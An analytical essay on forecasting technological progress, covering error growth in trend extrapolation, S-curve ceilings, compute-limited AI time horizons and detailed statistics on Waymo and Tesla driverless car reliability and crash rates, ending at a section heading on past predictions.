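An engineer might predict in 2026 that a machine will do a certain job in 2036. She thinks that the machine must become 64 times as reliable and that its reliability doubles every 20 months, so she allows ten years for six doublings. A reader who sees only the date might move the forecast to 2031 because he thinks people underestimate exponential growth. He would be counting the growth twice, because her ten years already include all six doublings. His argument would also apply equally well to 2031, and then to whatever date replaced it.

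The engineer could not have reached her ten-year forecast by assuming linear progress. If the machine's reliability rose every 20 months by an amount equal to its starting level, the machine would need 63 such steps to become 64 times as reliable, and would be ready in 2131.

If the reader could show that reliability doubles every ten months instead of 20, he would have a good argument for halving the waiting time, to five years. But he has to know what rate the engineer assumed to make that correction. Many forecasts don't state one, and some include time for testing or legal approval that faster technical progress would not shorten.

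Solar power is a real case where the assumed rate was visible. In 2014 the International Energy Agency published an optimistic scenario in which solar panels would generate 16% of the world's electricity in 2050. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, pointed out that if past growth continued, solar would reach 20% of all energy consumption by 2027. The agency had clearly assumed slower growth than the trend, so "sooner" was a meaningful claim. Solar supplied less than a tenth of the world's electricity in 2024, however, so the 2027 projection was still wrong. A market share cannot keep doubling, and Farmer and Lafond had tested their forecasting method on costs, not production.

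### Extrapolation tested on past technologies

Researchers usually test a forecasting method by hindcasting. They fit a trend only to data from before some past date, then compare its forecast with what happened next.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, did this for the costs of 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy and beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They compared six formulas. One was a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Another was Wright's law, which an engineer proposed for aircraft in 1936 and in which cost falls by a constant percentage each time total production to date doubles.

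Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was nearly as accurate. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. A close fit to past data is therefore weak evidence that a curve will forecast well. Computing was unusual only in how fast it improved, since many other technologies also improved roughly exponentially, but more slowly.

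The errors grew steadily the further ahead the forecasts were made. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030, they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The top of the range is four times the bottom after 11 years and more than 25 times after 21.

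Farmer and Lafond worked out why errors grow in this way. They treated the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here μ is the average yearly change and nₜ is a random shock with standard deviation K. In an ordinary trend line, a bad year is a temporary departure and the next point returns to the line. In a random walk the loss is permanent, and the forecast starts again from wherever the last year ended. If a forecaster estimates μ from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the variance of the error is

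K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from new shocks that accumulate over the forecast period. The second comes from misjudging the rate, an error that grows with every year of the forecast. The two are equal when τ equals m, meaning that the forecast covers as many years as the data. In longer forecasts, most of the variance comes from the misjudged rate. With six years of data on task length, this is true of any forecast more than six years ahead.

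Farmer and Lafond checked the formula against 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies, most of them based on very short records. Errors grew as predicted with how far ahead the forecast looked, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implied, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Once corrected for these runs, the formula predicted the size of the errors well up to 20 years ahead.

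Their forecast for solar panels shows what an honest interval looks like. A panel cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. Over the previous 33 years the price had fallen by about 10% a year, with a K of 0.15. The corrected formula gives these prices, in 2013 dollars:

| Year | Middle forecast | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.19–$1.28 |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.07–$1.29 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02–$1.18 |

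Even after 17 years of expected decline, there was about a 5% chance that the price would be higher than at the start.

The same calculation gives a range for a date. Farmer and Lafond imagined a rival technology that cost a third as much as solar panels in 2013 and did not improve. They found that the two trends would cross in 2024. If the rival's cost is fixed, their formula gives about a 10% chance that solar would already be cheaper in 2018 and a 22% chance that it would still be more expensive in 2033. The crossing date is therefore uncertain by many years in both directions, even though it is 11 years away and the record behind it is three times that long.

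Farmer and Lafond found that K rises almost in proportion to the rate of improvement, so the technologies that improve fastest also improve most erratically. A short doubling time therefore gives a forecast less precision than it seems to.

They found that forecasts improved with longer records, up to the 16 years they could test properly, which favours METR's long-run rate over its faster recent one. They also found that at distances beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than the trend predicted. Neither result rules out a lasting acceleration in AI, because the test averages over many technologies and some of them did change pace. But nothing in their results supports routinely moving dates earlier than the trend implies.

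### Records in video games and machine learning

Costs are easier to extrapolate than benchmark scores, which jump whenever someone sets a record. Erdil and Sevilla (2023) studied such records in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*. They began with speedrunning, in which players compete to finish a video game as fast as possible, because it has far more records per category than machine learning has per benchmark. They had 1,731 world records in 25 speedrunning categories and 1,552 improvements across 435 machine learning benchmarks, with no more than 13 on any one benchmark.

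In both speedrunning and machine learning, each new record tends to beat the last by less, and the improvement shrinks as a power of the number of records already set. In speedrunning the exponent is about −0.93, so the tenth improvement is typically about 12% as large as the first. In machine learning, where improvement is measured in the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, the exponent is about −0.57, so the tenth improvement is about 27% as large as the first.

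Erdil and Sevilla tested the pattern by hiding the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks and predicting its size. Their average error was 10.6%, compared with 16.9% for a forecast of no change. For speedrunning, they also simulated when new records would come. Their forecasts eight weeks ahead had an error of 3.2%, compared with 4.0% for a forecast of no change.

This is evidence that the next step on a benchmark is partly predictable. It is much weaker evidence for dated forecasts, because Erdil and Sevilla predicted the size of the next machine learning record but not its timing, and their speedrunning predictions looked only two months ahead. Their results also fit badly with steady exponential progress. If the odds of a correct answer doubled at regular intervals and records came at regular intervals, the improvements in log odds would stay the same size. Erdil and Sevilla found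 that the improvements shrank, while the time between records was roughly constant or slowly lengthening. However, the benchmarks in their main analysis had fewer than four usable improvements on average, and new tests usually offer large gains at first, so the pattern may be weak evidence about mature benchmarks such as ImageNet.

About one prediction in 50 was wrong by a factor of seven or more. The model implies that improvements ten times as large as recent ones should be about equally rare. AlexNet's win in 2012 broke every trend drawn through the earlier contests, but it was a smaller jump than that.

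### Why early data cannot reveal the ceiling

All of these methods assume that no ceiling is near. Early on, an S-curve is even closer to an exponential than a comparison with exact doubling suggests, because fitting a slightly longer doubling time removes most of the gap.

The table sets the earlier S-curve, with its ceiling of 100, beside the exponential that best fits the logarithms of its first five points.

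| Step | S-curve | Fitted exponential | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.02 | +2% |
| 1 | 1.98 | 1.97 | −1% |
| 2 | 3.88 | 3.81 | −2% |
| 3 | 7.48 | 7.36 | −2% |
| 4 | 13.9 | 14.2 | +2% |
| 6 | 39 | 53 | +35% |
| 8 | 72 | 199 | +176% |
| 10 | 91 | 744 | +716% |

The fitted exponential doubles every 1.05 steps and stays within 2.5% of the S-curve at the first five points. By step 10 it is eight times too high. METR's interval for a single model typically runs from about half to nearly twice the estimate, so differences of 2% would be undetectable in its data.

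*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains that early data contain a lot of information about an S-curve's initial growth and almost none about the damping that eventually stops it, while the reverse is true of late data.

Sometimes even perfect data would not reveal a curve's ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues describe a family of curves that grow exactly exponentially until they reach half their ceiling and then slow. Two such curves with ceilings of 100 and 1,000 are identical up to 50, so no number of measurements below that level could distinguish them. Similarly, when a product spreads first among enthusiasts, their behaviour gives no information about how many other people will later buy it.

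The ceiling of an ordinary logistic curve can be recovered in principle, but noise makes the estimate very poor. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) reports that data from the early and middle stages of a population's growth leave an extremely wide range of possible ceilings.

The errors also tend to go in one direction, with fitted S-curves placing the turning point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. Sandberg and colleagues recommend treating such a ceiling as a lower limit, unless there is reason to expect the damping to set in suddenly. The S-curve in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* fits this pattern, with a turning point less than six months before the newest model in its data.

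Knowing a trend's upper limit independently of the data helps a forecaster more than fitting a curve more closely to past results. Accuracy on ImageNet has a known maximum, so a forecaster could predict that it would level off before the scores showed it. Nobody knows of a comparable limit on the length of task an AI system can complete.

### The case for extrapolating anyway

Even if the data cannot show when a trend will end, a forecaster may do better to assume that it will continue. The inflation-adjusted price of solar panels fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013, and training compute has doubled about every six months since 2010. Both trends continued through changes of method that would have been hard to foresee. A succession of S-curves can produce such a trend, and a forecaster can extrapolate it without knowing which invention will start the next curve.

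Predictions that a trend will end have often been wrong. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Many others have since predicted an imminent peak, but Sandberg and colleagues noted in 2021 that production had kept rising. The forecasters had plenty of data and good reason to expect a limit, since oil is finite. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, a peer-reviewed paper that fitted an S-curve predicted a total of 14 million infections worldwide. A year later, the recorded number was at least ten times as high.

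Expert judgement may be no better a guide than the trend. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power that were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Their own method, which extrapolates the trend, has the advantage that its error has been measured.

This is a strong argument against trusting a slowdown date read off a curve, but it gives less reason to doubt that a slowdown will come. World oil production will peak eventually, and the failed predictions show only that the shape of the curve was a poor way to predict the year.

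### The case against

Extrapolation's record of success is partly a result of how researchers chose the cases. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. The 13 included crude oil, petrol, sugar and maize, as well as nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. The remaining 53 show how well extrapolation works for technologies that improved over the whole period, but a forecaster cannot know in advance which technologies will do so. Erdil and Sevilla likewise needed benchmarks on which researchers had repeatedly set new records.

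Choosing the steepest series makes this worse. A series that has risen unusually fast has probably had some luck as well as a high underlying rate, and the luck may not continue. The error formula allows for a misjudged rate in a technology picked at random, but not in one picked because its chart was impressive, which is how people usually pick the AI trends they extrapolate.

The more serious objection is that progress may depend on inputs that cannot keep growing. Moore's law treats cost as a function of time, and Wright's law treats it as a function of production. Nagy and colleagues found that the two gave nearly the same forecasts because production had grown exponentially in almost every case. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws' forecasts usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. The historical record therefore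 cannot show whether exponential improvement would continue if production stopped growing exponentially, although it would not if Wright's law is correct.

Compute plays the part of production in AI. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model METR's time horizon as a function of training compute and the quality of algorithms. They assume that better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. Since both compute and the horizon grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, it follows in their model that

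growth rate of the horizon = constant × growth rate of compute

If compute grew half as fast, the horizon would take twice as long to double.

To test part of their model, Whitfill and colleagues compared AI models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, though it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. They do not consider this decisive. Their model also excludes the possibility that AI systems speed up research so much that compute no longer limits it, in which case progress could accelerate even while compute growth slowed.

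They then applied OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which compute grows at about the past rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. The slowdown would delay AI systems reaching a 50% horizon of one month from 2029 to 2033, and an 80% horizon of one month by seven years.

If progress slows partway, the crossing-date formula becomes a sum of the time before the slowdown and the time after it. At seven months per doubling, a thousandfold improvement should take 5.8 years. If the doubling time rises to 14 months after three years, 5.1 doublings will be complete by then, and the remaining 4.8 will take another 5.6 years, for a total of 8.6 years. A 30-fold improvement would not be delayed, because it would finish before the slowdown.

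Faster progress now therefore shortens the delay, because it leaves less distance to cover at the slower rate. The 17-hour reading in spring 2026 was more than a year ahead of the seven-month trend that Whitfill and colleagues used, so their dates for month-long tasks may be too late. But the most demanding tasks still require the most further progress after growth slows. A simple extrapolation is especially likely to give too early a date for a job that, like driving, requires far more than 80% reliability.

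## The performance of driverless cars

Driving is the best-measured perception task that a machine must get right almost every time. A driverless car must keep recognising pedestrians, signals and other vehicles while it moves, and its performance can be measured in miles per failure. This figure can keep doubling, unlike accuracy on ImageNet, which cannot exceed 100%. But it depends on which events count as failures, and public records cover everything from a test driver taking the wheel to a death.

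Most of the records concern Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) places Waymo's cars at Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation. They do all the driving without supervision, but only inside an operating area, meaning the places, roads and conditions in which the service is allowed and able to run. Level 2 systems, which many new cars have, need an alert driver ready to take over.

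### Disengagements and California's reports

Since 2014 California has required companies that test automated cars on its public roads to report their disengagements every year. A disengagement occurs when a human driver takes over from an automated driving system, or the system hands control back. VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports* quotes the formal definition, which covers failures of the technology and cases in which safe operation "requires" the test driver to take over. Waymo (2019) reported one disengagement per 11,017 miles in 2018, half the rate of the year before.

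The word "requires" leaves each company to judge which takeovers were necessary, and Apple's report for 2018 shows how much that judgement matters. At first Apple reported everything, about one event per mile. From July it reported only the events it considered important, 28 in some 56,000 miles, as Piekniewski (2019) points out in *Autonomous vehicle safety myths and facts, 2019 update*. This change of definition made Apple's cars appear about 2,000 times as reliable, which is equivalent to eleven doublings.

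Companies also test on different roads, and one that tests on quiet suburban streets will report fewer takeovers than one that tests the same software in a city centre. Axios' *By the numbers* (2019) warns that the figures are self-reported and often misinterpreted. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

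The most advanced cars also drop out of the reports, because companies don't have to report disengagements from services that run under a deployment permit. All permit holders logged a total of just over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 alone. In any case, a car with nobody at the wheel has no driver to take over. The DMV has proposed replacing disengagements with other counts, including system failures, stuck vehicles and hard braking. In February 2026 it expected to finalise the new rules within the year.

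### Two estimates of the doubling time

Edwin Olson, who runs the driverless shuttle company May Mobility, extrapolated the disengagement record in about 2019. He estimated that performance doubled every 16 months and would reach human level near 2035. A simple calculation gives about the same date. Waymo's cars drove 11,017 miles per disengagement in 2018, and the human level can be taken as 100 million miles, roughly the distance Americans drive per road death. The gap is about 9,000-fold, or 13.1 doublings, which take 17.5 years at 16 months each.

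This calculation treats every takeover as a death, though most takeovers prevent something far milder, if they prevent anything. If one takeover in 1,000 prevented a death, the starting level would be 11 million miles instead of 11,000, and the date would move 13 years earlier, to about 2022. The target could also be the distance human drivers cover per injury crash, which is about 265,000 miles in the cities where Waymo operates. That is 4.6 doublings from 11,017 miles, and the trend would have reached it around the end of 2024. Nobody knows what share of takeovers prevented a fatal crash or an injury crash, so the same doubling time can support dates more than a decade apart.

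METR's 2025 comparison of different kinds of task included an estimate for Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which despite its name a driver has to supervise. The data came from Tesla FSD Tracker, a website that combines surveys with records from two tracking apps. METR left out software versions with few miles, gave city and highway driving equal weight, and converted distance into time by assuming speeds of 30 and 60 miles per hour. If disengagements come at random at a constant rate, and k is the average time between them, then the chance of driving for a time t without one is

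P(t) = e^(−t/k)

A car's 50% time horizon is the length of drive it has a 50% chance of completing without a takeover. METR calculated it by multiplying the average driving time between takeovers by ln 2, or about 0.69. A car that needs a takeover every 100 miles in the city averages 200 minutes between takeovers, so its horizon is 139 minutes.

METR found that this horizon doubled about every 20 months, compared with every two to six months for software and mathematics. The factor ln 2 does not affect that rate, but the data have other weaknesses. METR acknowledges that people may use FSD only in conditions they know it can handle, which would inflate the distances. If owners also try harder roads as the software improves, the measured trend will be slower than the real one. METR considers the choice of company a bigger problem, because Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla. Since 2017, Waymo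 has claimed thousands of miles between interventions, but METR could not tell how to interpret those claims, and Waymo does not publish the data METR would need.

The two estimates are close, but they only weakly support each other. Olson used takeovers by professional test drivers, while METR used takeovers by car owners, who also take over for reasons unrelated to safety.

### Each further nine

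Engineers often describe reliability by its number of nines. A system that works 99% of the time has two nines and one that works 99.9% has three, so each further nine cuts failures tenfold. Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's AI work, calls developing driverless cars a "march of nines". *Self-driving cars aren’t nearly a solved problem*, by strangecosmos, quotes an interview in which he says that a demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and that every further nine takes the same amount of work.

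If a company does the same amount of work each year, Karpathy's rule describes exponential progress, with failures falling tenfold at regular intervals. A tenfold improvement is 3.3 doublings. The table applies the two doubling times to a ride of 4.25 miles, the average for Waymo's rides in California in the third quarter of 2026.

| Rides without a failure | Miles per failure | Years from 90%, at 16 months per doubling | Years from 90%, at 20 months per doubling |
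|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 425 | 4.4 | 5.5 |
| 99.9% | 4,250 | 8.9 | 11.1 |
| 99.99% | 42,500 | 13.3 | 16.6 |
| 99.999% | 425,000 | 17.7 | 22.1 |
| 99.9999% | 4.25 million | 22.1 | 27.7 |

A faultless demonstration is evidence for the first row or perhaps the second. The human rate of one injury crash per 265,000 miles lies between the fourth and fifth rows, some 17 to 21 years later at these rates. A forecaster who thinks the demonstration shows nearly finished work will therefore make a prediction that is much too early, even if they know that progress is exponential.

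Each nine also takes ten times as much driving to check as the one before. To estimate the failure rate from ten failures, a company has to drive 425 miles at the first level and 4.25 million at the fifth.

### The test of 275 million miles

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, worked out in 2016 how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. Their best-known answer was 275 million miles without a single death. If r is the rate of deaths per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is very nearly e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that the cars are at least as safe as people, one needs a distance at which drivers with the human death rate would have only a 5% chance of such a clean record:

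n = −ln(0.05) ÷ r = 3.00 ÷ (1.09 per 100 million miles) = 275 million miles

The distance depends on the human death rate, which *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts at about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, with no improvement. At a rate of 1.4, the distance falls to 214 million miles.

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock named. But their test also requires the cars to cover that distance without a death, and each death increases the distance needed for the same confidence.

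| Deaths during the test | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes. It includes them in the category "serious injury or worse", where its published rates work out to three crashes. Waymo says its mileage is still too low to show a statistically significant difference in deaths alone.

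The formula also assumes one driver whose skill stays the same, but Waymo's total combines many versions of its software and hardware. A clean record set mostly by old versions would be weak evidence about the newest one. And the death rate in the formula covers the whole United States, while Waymo has driven its miles in and around five cities with little or no snow.

Driving 275 million miles without a death would be a demanding test even if the roads and software matched perfectly. Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance, so they would fail 95% of the time. Cars with a tenth of the human death rate would pass about three times in four. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, or driving 8.8 billion miles at the human rate, which is 32 times the distance Waymo has driven.

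Serious injuries happen often enough to give an answer much sooner. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the security researcher Schneier quotes a surgeon who compares the situation to a medical trial that doctors stop early because the treatment works so well that withholding it would be unethical. That argument depends on the crash comparison being sound.

### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo compares its crash rate with that of human drivers in the same areas. The rates are the number of vehicles involved in crashes per million miles, regardless of who was at fault.

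| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in the vehicle itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

Waymo's cars had three crashes with serious injuries, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Three is a small number, but even after allowing for chance, the reduction is at least 85%.

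The human figures come from police records and official traffic estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. They cover only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways, and Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Waymo counts vehicles instead of crashes because crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average. Comparing human crashes per mile with Waymo's crashed vehicles per mile would make Waymo look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

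Waymo's injury rate varies little between cities, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's rate is lower than the human rate by 65% in Los Angeles and by 90% in San Francisco, with the other cities in between. Most of this variation comes from the human rate, so an error in that rate would matter as much as an error in Waymo's own count.

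Federal researchers estimate that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's advantage would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo concedes that under-reporting may differ from one city to another.

The count of serious injuries also applies a stricter test to Waymo crashes than to human ones. A Waymo crash is counted only if the company's report to the federal government lists a serious injury or a death and a police report confirms it, while a human crash needs only the police report. If Waymo cannot get the police report in time, it marks the case as unknown. With only three Waymo crashes in the count, one or two missing cases would change the rate considerably, though not enough to close a gap of 55.

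Empty cars could also make the injury figures look better than they should. A taxi on its way to a customer has no occupants who could be injured, and 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard. Waymo answers that airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its advantage in crashes that set off an airbag is just as large. This is a good reply, since the airbag figures also have no correction for under-reporting.

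### What other researchers found

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), a critique of how people use official data about AI systems, ranks studies of crashes per mile above raw incident reports. It also cautions that comparisons with human drivers are only as valid as the human benchmark and the match between places and driving conditions. For example, Waymo's benchmark cannot adjust for the time of day because its traffic estimates are yearly averages, even though crash rates are generally higher late at night.

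The most useful outside check is the study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. The researchers started with the crash reports that driverless car companies sent to the federal government between 2021 and 2024. They removed hundreds of duplicates, then cases where the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash had happened, which left 736 crashes. The companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, so the researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash. They counted a crash if an airbag had opened, but not if someone complained of pain and left the scene. Only 22% of the crashes met this standard.

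Of these crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars without a driver, which had travelled about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same places would have had about 200 such crashes over that distance, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. For injury crashes, the rate was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

The results varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. Both San Francisco figures can be right, because IIHS included crashes that hurt nobody and its data end in 2024. But the injury figure alone doesn't show how much smaller the advantage was in ordinary collisions.

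The judgement about which crashes people would report could bias the result either way. If the researchers excluded too many of Waymo's minor crashes, Waymo's true advantage is smaller than reported. But to keep their insurance premiums down, human drivers often don't report crashes that a reasonable person would report, which makes the human crash rate look too low.

Insurance claims data do not depend on what people report to the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo. Property damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers, and bodily injury claims were 92% lower. Compared only with human drivers of recent cars, which have better safety equipment, they were 86% and 90% lower.

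All these comparisons measure Waymo's cars against the average for all drivers, including those who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers but says nobody knows how many miles such people drive. So there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than the people now driving on the same streets, but much weaker evidence about how they compare with a careful driver.

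### Whether the crash rate is still falling

A doubling time can be calculated only if the crash rate is falling steadily, however low it is. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how the rate has changed. In an explanation of its statistics, Waymo uses an earlier count of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. The total had grown to about 80 by June 2026, so the next 200 million miles added about 46, or 0.23 per million.

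The rate therefore roughly halved between the two stretches. Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles by the end of 2024 and 170.7 million by the end of 2025, so the midpoints of the two stretches are more than a year apart. This implies a halving time of somewhat over a year, which is not far from Olson's 16 months. But a single halving does not establish a trend. Because of chance variation, the true reduction could be anywhere from a quarter to two thirds, and Waymo also entered new cities and neighbourhoods in the meantime.

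Waymo's rate of injury crashes has changed little relative to that of human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that Waymo's researchers found a rate 80% below the human one after 7.1 million miles of driving. After 271.3 million miles, it was 82% below. Waymo has refined the human benchmark since the first estimate, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

There may also be a level below which the crash rate cannot fall. Nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, where its rate is only 48% lower than that of human drivers, compared with 96% lower at intersections. Waymo does not publish who was at fault. If other drivers ran into its cars in many of these cases, better software can prevent only some of them, and the rest will keep the measured crash rate above zero, as wrong labels did with the measured error rate on ImageNet.

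California's regulator counts every contact as a collision, however slight. By that count, Waymo had 6.0 collisions per million miles in the third quarter of 2026, down from about 10 in the previous quarter and the lowest of the seven quarters on record. Hubbard notes that collisions per ride also fell, by 29%, so the growth in empty driving does not explain the drop. A single quarter is too short to establish a trend.

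### Remote help and the San Francisco power cut

When one of Waymo's driverless cars meets something unusual, it can contact an employee, who looks at the scene and supplies information while the car continues to drive itself. In the third quarter of 2026 the company reported 161,824 stops in California at which its remote staff helped a car. That is about four for every 100 rides, or one every 206 miles.

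On this measure, Waymo's service is between the first and second rows of the table of nines. It has one injury crash per 1.5 million miles, which puts it between the fifth and sixth rows when measured by injury crashes. A forecast that driverless cars will reach "99.999% reliability" by some date could therefore be true already or be many years from coming true, depending on the measure.

The figure also looks far worse than the 11,017 miles between disengagements that Waymo reported for 2018. But the two figures count different events, since a request for advice at a confusing junction is not an emergency takeover. Joining them into one series would suggest that the cars became 50 times less reliable during the years in which Waymo removed the drivers.

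Remote help works as long as the cars do not all need it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo (2026) told the state regulator that there were no notable problems until about 5 p.m., when requests began to far exceed the usual number and staff fell behind. Some cars waited at the dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

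Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that counted as needing outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the remaining cases, people had to retrieve the car. Police or fire crews moved two cars by hand. Waymo notes that some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic, and that it cannot always tell whether the help was necessary.

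The roboticist Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, concludes that Waymo did not have enough people on duty. He also describes the company paying gig workers about $20 for tasks such as closing a door that a passenger left open. He thinks the rate of human intervention will decide whether driverless taxis are profitable. That rate was 4.9 remote stops per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters of 2026, so the need for help grew in proportion to the miles driven.

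Waymo has since added an alarm for sudden surges in requests and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power, which should prevent the same failure from happening again. The general problem is harder because all the cars run much the same software, so an event that makes one fail will make hundreds fail at the same moment. Average miles per failure is a useful measure when failures are spread out, but it doesn't show the risk of a day like this one.

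### The growth in rides

The number of rides has grown faster than any other measure in the field. Waymo reported about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and over 500,000 in April 2026. That tenfold rise in 23 months is a doubling about every seven months, the same as METR's long-run rate for task length. Because the April figure is a minimum, the actual doubling time may be slightly shorter. Waymo aimed to reach one million rides a week by the end of 2026, and doubling every seven months would have got it there in November. By early December, it had published no total higher than April's.

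The official counts for California, the largest part of the service, are more exact. Waymo has to file them with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates ride-hailing and charter car companies in the state. The May 2025 figure comes from CleanTechnica's *Waymo at Nearly 1 Million Paid Trips a Month in California* (2025), the September 2025 figure from Donnelly's *Waymo surpasses 1 million monthly rides in California* (2025), and the latest from Hubbard.

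| Month | Driverless rides in California | Multiple of the year before | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 876,000 | 6 | 4.6 months |
| September 2025 | about 1,000,000 | 2.8 | 8 months |
| September 2026 | 1,528,823 | 1.5 | 20 months |

Waymo's growth in California has slowed sharply. It reached a record of about 357,000 rides a week there in September 2026, only 8% above the previous peak in April. If California stayed at the September level, Waymo's other cities would have to provide about 643,000 rides a week to reach the goal of one million. They provided about 170,000 in April, if the national total was close to 500,000.

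Some of the slowdown was temporary. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months and resumed at the end of July. Rides in September were 24% above the average for July and August. But the fleet's mileage rose 18% from the second quarter to the third while rides fell 3%. Hubbard suggests that Waymo may have added cars faster than customers or been preparing to serve new areas.

None of these explanations concerns how well the cars drive, and most of the earlier growth did not come from better driving either. A company can double its rides by buying cars and opening in another city while its software stays the same. The ride counts show that Waymo was confident enough to expand and that customers came. They cannot be used to calculate a doubling time for reliability, although people cite curves like this one when they call progress in driverless cars exponential.

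### Operating areas and Tesla's service

The area open to Waymo is also growing. In August 2026 CPUC (2026) ruled on a safety plan for passengers that covered new parts of northern and southern California and a new vehicle, the Ojai. Waymo's next filing listed 6,298 census tracts in 18 counties where it may carry passengers, up from 1,796 in five. The public version leaves out the number of trips in each tract, so it doesn't show where Waymo actually carries passengers. Waymo expects to open the new areas gradually.

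Tesla is much harder to assess. In California it offers rides under the kind of permit that a limousine company holds, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*. That permit does not require the safety and mileage reports that Waymo has to file. A CPUC official stated in March 2026 that Tesla "is not operating an autonomous vehicle service" in the state. In January 2026, Brooks did not consider Tesla's service operational in the sense that Waymo's is.

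Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not the miles driven or whether a person was at the wheel, and IIHS found that only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage. Because Tesla does not report the mileage of its unsupervised cars, nobody outside the company can calculate their crash rate or how fast it is changing. METR's estimated 20-month doubling time is for supervised driving by Tesla's customers, so it cannot be used to predict when the same software could drive without supervision.

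## Dated predictions about driving and other perception tasks

People predicted when machines would be able to do perception tasks long before anyone could measure how many miles a self-driving car travels per failure. Many of the predicted dates have passed, and the forecasts were wrong in both directions, with some dates too early and others too late, in some cases by decades.

### A summer for computer vision

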